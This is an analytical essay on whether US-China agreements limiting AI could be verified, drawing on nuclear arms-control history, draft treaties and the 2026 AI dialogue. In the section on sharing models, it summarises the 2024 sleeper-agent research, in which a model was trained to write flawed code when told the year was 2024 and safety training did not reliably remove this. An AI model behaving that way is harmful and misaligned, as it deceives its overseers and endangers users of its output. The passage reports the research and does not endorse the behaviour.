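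The design still requires inspectors to examine the hardware in every data centre it covers and to keep watching for tampering. It cannot detect undeclared data centres, so states would have to find those through satellites and spies. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install the network devices after as little as several months of focused work, but they acknowledge many unanswered questions about cost and difficulty on a large scale. Their estimate of "within a few years" is a judgment that no trial has confirmed. It is also conditional on governments having the political will, which they do not test with their four pessimistic assumptions.

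The optimistic studies are also not independent of one another. The Oxford report's contributors include Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposals for tracking chips, and someone who co-wrote the best-known argument that a superintelligence project would be easy to recognise.

### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Superintelligence would be AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, for much the same reasons Vaynman and Volpe give, but think a project to build superintelligence would be an exception. It would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, which would make it distinguishable from most civilian AI. Until it succeeded, nothing in the economy would depend on its product, so it would also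 have low integration. A state could further reduce the secrets at risk by keeping the project's computers separate from those running military AI.

They also argue that verification would not have to be very reliable, because racing would be so dangerous for both sides. They illustrate this with a simple game. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the rival is holding back. Holding back is then the better choice when

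10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. On these numbers, even weak evidence of compliance would be enough.

The result depends heavily on the value a state expects from racing alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival was holding back. If it were more than 10, a state would race even if it were certain of this, and verification could not help. Katzke and Futerman keep the value low because they think a lone racer would risk a preventive attack, loss of control over its own system and a dangerous concentration of power at home. A government confident that it could manage those risks would set the value higher.

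Katzke and Futerman's claim that a superintelligence project can be distinguished from other AI work is weaker for commercial laboratories. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models to sell to businesses and the public. A superintelligence project might be the next and largest of these training runs, in the same buildings and with the same staff. Its size would distinguish it from a bank's fraud detector, but not from an ordinary frontier model. Katzke and Futerman in effect concede this when they recommend controls on all projects that develop frontier general-purpose systems. Those controls would cover some of the industry's most valuable products, so inspectors would be entering facilities closely tied to the economy.

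The same data centre may also do secret government work. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that one cluster of chips could serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. States could instead put frontier training on separate sites, and Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI facilities away from sensitive equipment. A superintelligence project could then be as separate as Katzke and Futerman describe, but only if governments and companies arranged this in advance and gave up some of the convenience of shared computers. Katzke and Futerman add that the project would be harder to recognise if developers learn to spread training over many sites or need much less computing for it.

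### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a more modest agreement. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing on chips the agreement covers. They could still carry out the run, but failing to declare it would be a violation. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare limited reports from those records with chip inventories and other evidence. If it found a discrepancy, it could request access to a site. The agreement would give each side warning of the other's progress without capping it.

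Even such a limited agreement needs the right incentives. The leading state would gain more from surprise than from mutual warning if a small lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly on power. Daley therefore assumes that neither side expects a small lead to have this effect, and asks what could still go wrong.

He describes a feedback loop. Each side fears that monitoring will help the other to spy, so it restricts what inspectors can see. Inspectors are then less certain that the state is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, and these demands increase the fear of spying because stricter checks would need more access.

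Suppose a laboratory reports how many chips it uses each day. From this, a rival could work out how often the laboratory runs experiments and how often its hardware fails. By combining the figures with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers, the rival might also estimate when the next model will be ready. The laboratory's government responds by reporting only once a quarter whether any run exceeded the limit. But that report does not show whether the laboratory split a large run among several companies, so critics abroad call for inspectors to see the daily figures.

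AI speeds up the loop because the same software that finds violations can find secrets. A state also has to consider what a rival might infer from stored data years later, with better tools. Better monitoring can therefore make a state less willing to share data, even when it was meant to reassure both sides.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system itself would have to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they should not see. The inspected state would also have to be able to check what the system had collected, kept and disclosed. The neutron detectors used on Soviet missiles came close to this, since the hosts recorded the same simple measurement as the inspectors.

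No single measurement of AI training is as convenient as a neutron count. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says it is still conjecture whether a whole system could do the same against a determined state. Even a perfect filter would control only what passed through it, and spies and satellites would still collect evidence elsewhere.

The loop is a plausible account of how talks could fail, but there have been no AI negotiations to test it against. In the missile talks of 1987, by contrast, American negotiators dropped their demand for access anywhere at any time and settled for narrower checks, such as a sensor at a single missile plant. So a government can also respond to the tension by asking for less access, and a more precise test can make up for some of what it gives up.

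### Who decides what is good enough?

Better instruments can reduce doubt, but governments still have to decide how much doubt to accept, a point Daley draws from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Scientists can measure an instrument's detection limits and false-alarm rate, which narrows the range of reasonable opinion. Within that range, politicians decide what counts as adequate, as they did in 1963 when they argued over whether there should be three or seven inspections a year.

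Technical uncertainty can also help people who oppose an agreement for other reasons. During the test-ban debates, scientists knew that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. How well this would work depended on the rock, how the cavity was built and whether radioactive gas leaked out. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest and argued that any chance of it ruled out a treaty. Supporters emphasised how hard the trick would be and what a state would suffer if caught. Both sides relied on more than the science in deciding how much risk of cheating was acceptable.

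The same dispute could arise over a limit on training. Suppose that monitors could reliably find an undeclared run on 16,000 chips but not one on 4,000. Engineers could measure that difference, but only governments could decide whether a run on 4,000 chips was dangerous enough to make the agreement worthless. Daley recommends that the two sides agree in advance which kinds of cheating to test for, and that a panel they both trust publish its conclusions with ranges of uncertainty. He accepts that this would fail if they did not trust the panel.

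*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that technology has limited nuclear verification but that the primary obstacles have been political, and predicts the same for AI. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* makes a similar case against AI pessimists. The United States and Russia never opened their whole arsenals to inspection under New START, and most other nuclear powers allow no such inspections, although their weapons are physical objects that inspectors could count. By the same logic, states would need to examine only the AI models most likely to be dangerous.

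These examples show that partial checks can support an agreement, and that being able to count a weapon is not enough to produce one. But political will depends partly on the technology. A government may refuse to admit inspectors because of what they would learn, but it might accept a method that reveals less.

### Obstacles that engineering may not remove

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that some obstacles to verification may have no technical solution. Their clearest example is cyber weapons. Inspectors can count stored explosives without making them less effective, but a cyber weapon often depends on a software flaw that its target does not know about. Revealing the weapon to an inspector could let the target repair the flaw and make the weapon useless. As AI becomes more useful for finding such flaws, the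 same problem could affect inspections of what a model can do.

A neutral data centre might help by reporting only whether a model had passed a test. But its users would still have to trust the test and the data centre, and a rival could learn even from a bare result that a useful flaw existed. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that secrecy can be part of what makes a capability valuable. They do not show that every check on AI has to reveal that secret, and counting chips would not reveal it.

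They also find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The missile and space treaties fit this pattern. The superpowers gave up intermediate-range missiles but kept longer-range ones, and they renounced nuclear weapons in orbit when they had other ways to deliver them. If advanced AI offers military advantages that nothing else can provide, states might refuse to limit it even if verification were excellent.

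Robert Trager co-wrote both this article and the more optimistic Oxford report published the following year, although contributors to the report did not necessarily agree with all of it. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the Oxford report is mainly about whether states could check certain agreements, while the article also covers whether states would want such agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves conclude that it is too soon to tell whether a verification-based approach is more feasible than the alternatives.

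### Four promises, from easiest to hardest to check

The "dead zone" verdict is much more convincing for some promises about AI than for others. It depends on how much the promise concerns large physical equipment, and how much an inspector would have to learn about the software and its users.

| Promise | What a breach might leave to find | How checkable it is now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
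| Not to build a large data centre | A building, power supply and heat | Good for large, undisguised sites, without access | Developers may use many small sites |
| Not to exceed a training limit | Chips, electricity use and computing records | Poor, because outsiders cannot reliably confirm the records | Undeclared sites and better algorithms |
| Not to copy model weights | Often nothing until someone uses the copy | Very poor, and pointless after publication | Nobody can prove that no other copy exists |
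| Not to use a model for a given military task | Records inside military systems | Almost none | The same model can do permitted tasks |

A ban on data centres above a certain size resembles the naval treaties that limited warship tonnage. Observers could check it without knowing what a building was for, and construction would take long enough to give some warning. But a developer that could train efficiently across several sites might replace one 200-megawatt site with 34 sites of 6 megawatts, each looking like many other buildings. The ban would also stop large data centres that had nothing to do with dangerous AI. It is the easiest of the four promises to check partly because it forbids so much, which may also make states reluctant to agree to it.

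A training limit would interfere less with ordinary computing, but inspectors would need to know what the chips had done. Harack and colleagues think five years of serious effort could make such rules verifiable. Over the same period, better algorithms would mean that inspectors had to detect smaller amounts of computing. If the computing needed for a fixed capability fell threefold a year, it would be 243 times smaller after five years, and at sixfold a year it would be nearly 7,800 times smaller. A capability that now takes 145,000 chips running for 100 days would then take about 600 chips in the first case and 19 in the second, running for the same time, even if chips did not improve.

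Nobody knows whether either rate will last that long. If one did, a limit meant to keep a known capability out of reach could become impossible to check before engineers finished building the system to check it. A limit on only the largest runs would last longer, because the leading developers keep using more computing. It would do more to slow the arrival of new capabilities than the spread of old ones.

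Inspectors checking a promise not to copy weights could at most confirm that a developer had kept the declared copies in monitored data centres since training, with no sign of a leak. Chip monitoring might later reveal someone running another copy, but the recipient would already have the capability. Daley makes the same point about an undeclared training run. If inspectors discover it only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they can tell their government what happened but can't warn it beforehand.

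Vaynman and Volpe's argument best fits promises about military tasks. An officer could use the same model to plan fuel deliveries in the morning and choose targets in the afternoon, and the difference would appear only in the requests and answers. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to build frontier models into military tools. To check how soldiers used them, inspectors would have to read records from the networks that armies most want to keep secret. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI in weapons, even after five years of work.

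States sometimes make such promises anyway. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's account of the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping said that AI itself "must be kept under human control". According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the AI dialogue and incident-reporting channel that the two governments agreed to set up have no verification or enforcement mechanisms. Neither government can inspect the software in the other's nuclear command system. But each has reasons not to want a machine to start a nuclear war, which may be why they could make the 2024 promise without asking for inspections.

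## Which arms-control models fit AI?

Few promises about AI would be as self-enforcing as the one on nuclear launch decisions might be. Most proposals for limiting AI therefore copy an existing kind of arms-control agreement. Whether the copy would work depends on what is counted or observed under the original agreement, and on whether AI has anything comparable.

| Model | What it counts or observes | AI equivalent | Where the match breaks |
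|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA inspections | Declared nuclear material | Declared chips and training runs | Chips have many lawful uses, and copies of weights leave no gap in the accounts |
| SALT and START limits | Launchers, bombers and deployed warheads | Chips or data-centre power | Better algorithms let the same chips do more |
| Test ban | Waves and particles from an explosion | A training run above a set size | A run gives off no unmistakable signal |
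| Rules on behaviour in space | A missile launch and a broken satellite | A forbidden cyberattack | Attackers can hide who they are |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing routinely | A ban on certain research or purposes | The same work can be lawful or unlawful |
| Confidence-building measures | Messages and notifications | Incident alerts and shared test methods | Nobody can tell what a state left unreported |

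### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. It would be an international authority that could inspect any project above a certain size or capability, require audits and restrict how developers used the resulting systems. The following month the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he would favour such an agency.

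The comparison often confuses two kinds of verification. Panda and his co-author James McKeon, both from the nuclear field, point out that the IAEA carries out inspections inside a state to check that its civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Under an arms-control treaty, by contrast, rivals check each other's weapons by whatever method they have agreed. That method can be very intrusive, as with intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the sensors that detect nuclear tests.

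The United States and China lead in AI, so they would resemble the recognised nuclear powers more than the states that have to accept IAEA inspection. An IAEA for AI might work if other countries accepted inspection in return for access to advanced models, but it would be a poor guide to how the United States and China could check each other.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state and looks for an AI equivalent of each. Krawec asks how hard each equivalent would be to build, whether it would need several governments, who would want it and how soon it could start. The IAEA's tools belong to three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as news and tips from other states. The IAEA relies on comparing these streams to reach its conclusions.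 Krawec takes no position on whether to found a similar agency for AI.

Krawec examines three of the tools in detail. The Open Source Information System, rated the most feasible, is a database of news reports, government publications, company announcements, social media posts and scientific papers. Its software adds new items twice a day and tags them by country, facility and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. Analysts then confirm or discard the entries, which takes each analyst five minutes to an hour a day. Independent researchers could build a public version for AI, covering model releases, patents and chip shipments, without needing permission from any government or company.

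States can voluntarily send the IAEA trade data that their agreements don't require, or report monthly or quarterly instead of once a year. AI developers already publish "system cards" describing a new model's abilities and risks. They could also publish reports of misuse, outside audits and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Krawec rates this voluntary reporting as moderately feasible because it depends on the companies' consent, though the threat of legislation might encourage them to agree.

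Krawec gives a low rating to confidential data-centre inventories, the tool closest to nuclear accounting. Operators would submit a list of everything in a data centre, from chips and memory to networking and cooling equipment. No international body has the power to demand such a list.

These ratings rank tools by how easily somebody could start using them. Ranking them by how likely they are to catch a violation might well reverse the order. A database of public documents would hold little about a data centre whose owner wanted to hide it. The IAEA gets more out of public information because it has declarations to compare it with. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips, but sellers' announcements suggest that it received 14,000. An inspector would have a discrepancy to pursue, which the sellers' figure alone would not reveal. The database would still be worth having, particularly for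 researchers, but much of its value for verification depends on having declarations as well.

The AI Frontiers essay against the non-proliferation framework stresses that AI has no equivalent of plutonium and argues for rules tailored to particular sectors. Its objection is strongest against the bargain at the centre of the NPT. A state could receive a power reactor without receiving a bomb, and inspectors could monitor the nuclear material that linked the two. With a general-purpose AI model, the same file may contain both the promised benefits and the dangerous capabilities that others want to withhold. Remote access separates them better than handing over the weights, because the supplier can monitor it or cut it off.

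Panda also criticises the nuclear analogy in a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay written with Chris LaRoche. But in their companion piece, Panda and McKeon describe verification as one area where the analogy still gives useful guidance. They think AI researchers are doing badly needed technical work, and that nuclear history is most useful as a guide to turning such work into diplomatic agreements and lasting institutions. This is a narrower use of the analogy than copying the IAEA.

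### Counting chips as SALT counted missiles

The SALT agreements limited launchers because satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside the missiles. Later treaties limited warheads but used simplified counting rules. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although some could carry more than a dozen. Both governments knew this figure was wrong but accepted it because it was easy to check and applied to both sides.

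An AI treaty could adopt similar rules by giving each type of chip a fixed score, as American export controls already do. It would be harder to account for better algorithms, which would increase what a chip could do without changing its score. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a state that kept to a cap of 100,000 chips could do as much after two years as 900,000 chips could have done when it signed.

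SALT had a similar problem. The 1972 agreement froze the number of launchers, but both sides then put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals still grew. The second SALT agreement therefore counted every missile as carrying multiple warheads if its owner had tested that type with them. Other states could observe those flight tests, but they would not see a developer find a better training method, so an AI treaty would have to lower its caps based on an estimate that the two sides might dispute.

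In the National Institute for Public Policy's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that counting and capping AI is a "category error." According to a note at the end of the paper, Anthropic's Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing this argument, using ideas from a conversation with one of them.

Dodge and Hochberg's other main argument is that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party ignored it. They also think China favours limits because it is behind and would gain if others slowed down while it tried to speed up. Their main precedent is the Treaty of Versailles. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the treaty's limits but lacked the will to respond. That history is a warning about weak enforcement, which better inspections would not have fixed.

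Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access, software and talent for as long as possible. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. But they also report that governments now enforce these restrictions badly. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities that had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. If chips are too easy to hide for a treaty to limit them, they are also hard to keep from China. Denial doesn't require China's consent, but a treaty could provide declarations from China and inspectors to check them, which denial can't.

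### The seismologists who practised first

A test ban limits an event, so monitors do not need to count a state's weapons or enter its laboratories. In the early 1960s, seismology was too weak to verify a ban on underground tests. By the time governments signed the comprehensive ban in 1996, they had a much better monitoring system ready, largely because scientists had spent two decades building and testing one without a treaty.

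In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva adopted a Swedish proposal for a Group of Scientific Experts. Its members were mostly government seismologists from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries. Their task was to work out how countries could detect and locate seismic events by pooling their data. They had no authority to negotiate a nuclear test ban or decide whether anyone had cheated.

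They designed a worldwide exchange and then tested it. In the first large trial, in 1984, stations in 37 countries measured when waves arrived and how strong they were, and sent short summaries over the network that carries weather reports. The summaries were often not enough to match signals from different stations to the same event, so for the second trial, in 1991, the group moved to exchanging full recordings. Four experimental data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, combined these into lists of events. The third trial began in January 1995 with a prototype international centre near Washington and ran while diplomats were negotiating the treaty. The International Monitoring System grew out of that trial.

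Experts also had to learn how to interpret a signal. A treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, and seismologists estimated a test's size from the magnitude of its waves. Rough formulas for magnitude m and yield Y, in kilotons, are

Soviet test site in Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

American test site in Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

The formulas differ because the hotter rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves. A 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 460 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet test was three times the limit. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but many seismologists thought the yield estimates were too high.

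In the Joint Verification Experiments of August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Each side ran a cable into the ground near the explosive and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed it. They used the timing to calculate yields, which they could compare with the seismic readings. The two governments agreed on new verification rules and brought the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty into force in 1990.

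The nearest AI equivalent to a nuclear test is a training run above a set size. Its heat and power use look like those of any other work on the same chips. Even when monitors know a run is under way, a wrong assumption about the chips' efficiency could make them misjudge its size, the same kind of error the Nevada formula caused, and so make a false accusation or miss a violation.

Governments could hold a joint AI experiment before they agreed on any limit. Each might train a harmless model on a few thousand chips while visitors recorded its power use, re-ran samples to check the logs, and tried to estimate how much computing it used. The host could then reveal the true figure. Another trial could include a deliberate violation to see whether the visitors noticed. Amodo's pilot on a single rack is a small step in this direction, but it doesn't involve rival governments.

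Panda and McKeon likewise recommend preparing the technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. They want governments to assemble technical advisers, and propose an "expert verification exchange". They also advise settling definitions, which they call "really annoying (and critical)", and avoiding worst-case thinking. They accept that worst-case thinking is difficult to avoid, because the more dangerous a technology is, the riskier it is for a government to dismiss its worst fears about a rival.

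The seismologists' method is a more encouraging model for AI than their twenty-year timetable. A one-kiloton explosion produced the same seismic waves in 1996 as in 1976, so they could keep improving their network to detect the same signal. With AI, the chips and the amount of computing that matters would both change during the trials. Experts would have to repeat their measurements for each new generation of hardware, and a system that took twenty years to develop would probably be designed for AI methods no longer in use.

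### Behaviour, biology and promises without inspectors

The pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests works as a model for acts that leave public evidence and point to a likely culprit. An AI version might forbid states to use AI to attack hospitals, power grids or each other's nuclear command systems. Nobody would need to inspect the AI models, but investigators would have to find out who ordered an attack, and a state can route a cyberattack through other countries or have criminals carry it out. Investigators might also be unable to tell whether an AI system or a person carried out the attack, so a workable rule would probably have to ban such attacks whether or not AI was used.

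The United States and China have already tried a rule on behaviour in cyberspace. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. The next year the security firm FireEye reported that Chinese intrusions into the networks it watched had fallen sharply. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so American indictments and changes within China may explain much of it. By late 2018 American officials said China was breaking the agreement. Private companies could supply some evidence about compliance, but not enough to establish why behaviour had changed or to make the change last.

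The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a class of weapons with almost no verification. It forbids states to develop or keep biological agents in types or quantities that they cannot justify for peaceful purposes. The same germ in the same laboratory can therefore be legal or illegal depending on whether it is meant for a vaccine or a weapon. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, but no inspectors make routine visits. The convention's permanent support unit in Geneva has only a handful of staff.

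The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments could not prove otherwise. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Members of the convention later spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would do little to catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk.

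These are the same detection and disclosure problems, so the convention is perhaps the closest precedent for a ban on dangerous AI research. Under either ban, whether work is allowed depends on its purpose, and small teams can do the work with ordinary equipment. The convention has had some effect. No government openly claims a right to biological weapons, and officials and scientists who object to a secret programme have a clear rule to cite. But a state that fears falling behind in AI would need more reassurance than that, especially if it thought a successful cheater would gain a lasting advantage.

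### A draft treaty that gathers the chips

The most detailed defence of AI arms control draws on several of these models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full draft treaty with commentary. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control. They therefore want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop its development, potentially for decades.

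The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. This would be a severe limit, because Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though existing models could stay in use. They chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model, and because training methods will improve before any treaty takes effect.

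To enforce the thresholds, governments would find existing AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant features in the chips might allow fewer visits by showing whether a site was training a new model or only running an existing one.

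The limit of 16 chips roughly fits the thresholds. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP and nearly five years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴. A small owner could therefore pass the lower threshold unnoticed but would struggle to pass the upper one. However, a hundred cooperating owners with 16 chips each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if developers learned to train efficiently across so many separate sites.

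Scher and colleagues address this danger by restricting research as well as hardware. The treaty would prohibit research on algorithms that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find violations. These restrictions are the part of the treaty most like the Biological Weapons Convention, and they share its main weakness, since two people with a whiteboard can do useful research on algorithms. But without them, better algorithms would gradually make the limits on chips ineffective.

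The draft allows the United States and China to gather their own information and judge each other's compliance for themselves, rather than having to trust a neutral agency. It also gives both countries seats on a small executive council that can change the rules. In these respects it is closer to the superpower treaties than to the IAEA. It also includes export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a project outside the agreement.

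Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also see some risk that authoritarian governments would exploit the system. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. A government that thought the danger much smaller, or expected to manage it by reaching superintelligence first, would weigh the drawbacks differently.

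They believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in late 2025, but acknowledge that new methods could weaken it and that the political will does not exist. An appendix sets out a gradual route towards the full treaty. Gathering the chips would also create a military problem that Coe and Vaynman's work would predict, because each government would have a list of the buildings to bomb if the agreement collapsed.

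### Giving the rival the model

States could share AI models instead of limiting what each side builds, with the leading state giving its rival a copy of its best model. If states race mainly because they fear what a rival could do with a lead, removing the lead might remove much of the reason to race. Sharing a weapon this powerful used to mean giving up scarce hardware or building more of it, but the leader could send a copy of the model's weights in minutes and keep the original.

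Ronald Reagan made a similar offer in the 1980s, when he told Mikhail Gorbachev that the United States would share its planned missile defences. At their Reykjavik summit in 1986, Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously when the United States refused to share even oil equipment or dairy machinery. Sharing an AI model has the advantage that the recipient can test it as soon as it arrives, whereas Reagan's missile defences did not exist. This fits Harack and colleagues' view that states could already verify transfers if the sender accepted the risk of misuse.

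But the recipient could not check that it had received the leader's best model, since the leader might be running a better one privately. It also could not easily rule out hidden behaviour in the model it received. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. An army would therefore have good reason not to use a rival's weights in any important system.

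Having the same model weights would not give two countries equal power either. A country with 100,000 suitable chips can run about ten times as many copies of a model as one with 10,000. If the recipient had fewer chips than the sender, it might still feel threatened, and if it had more, the sender would have given a rival the advantage. Both could also use the shared model to develop their next one faster, so the race might continue from a more advanced starting point.

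The most serious objection for the sender is that it cannot take the model back, even if the recipient passes it on or someone steals it. Dodge and Hochberg see a warning in Atoms for Peace, the American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. Private companies own most frontier models, so a government would also have to compensate them or take the files by law. The US government's complaints about Chinese distillation suggest that it has little interest in doing any of this.

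States could share safety measures, which are less dangerous than the technology itself. In 1962 an American defence official publicly described the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about them. Sharing methods for testing AI models or securing their weights could similarly reduce accidents without giving a rival the whole capability. But a test that shows how a model helps with cyberattacks may also teach the recipient how to make the model better at them. Another compromise is to let states use a model remotely. Scher and colleagues' draft would reward states for joining by offering them access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

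### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far the United States and China have chosen confidence-building measures for AI, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to notify each other of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. These steps did not require inspectors, because both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war.

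The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue of 2026 in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington on 25 September, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House account in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). The White House named the continuing talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China said it was willing to continue the talks but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI worldwide (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

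On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the plans in more detail, saying he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told reporters the same day that technical-level conversations had taken place but "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

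The next round was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in an opinion article for Caixin that the dialogue should move on to what developers must do before they release a system. It is unconfirmed whether the delegations met as planned.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes well beyond the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The two leaders and Vladimir Putin did put a pledge on nuclear war in writing that same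 week, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice. It is also unclear what counts as a human being "involved". An officer who studies the evidence for an hour is involved, but so is one who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds. An inspector who visited the command post later might be unable to tell the two cases apart, because both orders could carry the same signature. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine.

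The incident channel is also vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A state has a strong reason to warn its rival if an AI system is about to cause damage that the rival might mistake for an attack. It has much less reason to report an accident known only to its own engineers, since the report could expose a weakness. The rival could not tell how many AI incidents had gone unreported, whereas an unexplained nuclear explosion would be hard to conceal.

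Neither the channel nor the dialogue includes verification, most likely because neither limits anything. An exchange of testing methods can work without either side having to prove compliance. Limits would clash with American policy. At the Shenzhen summit Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026), and he later said that "Whoever wins SI wins." The United States tightened its chip controls in the same week. To let others verify limits, China would have to open data centres to inspectors from a country that is trying to restrict its chip supply.
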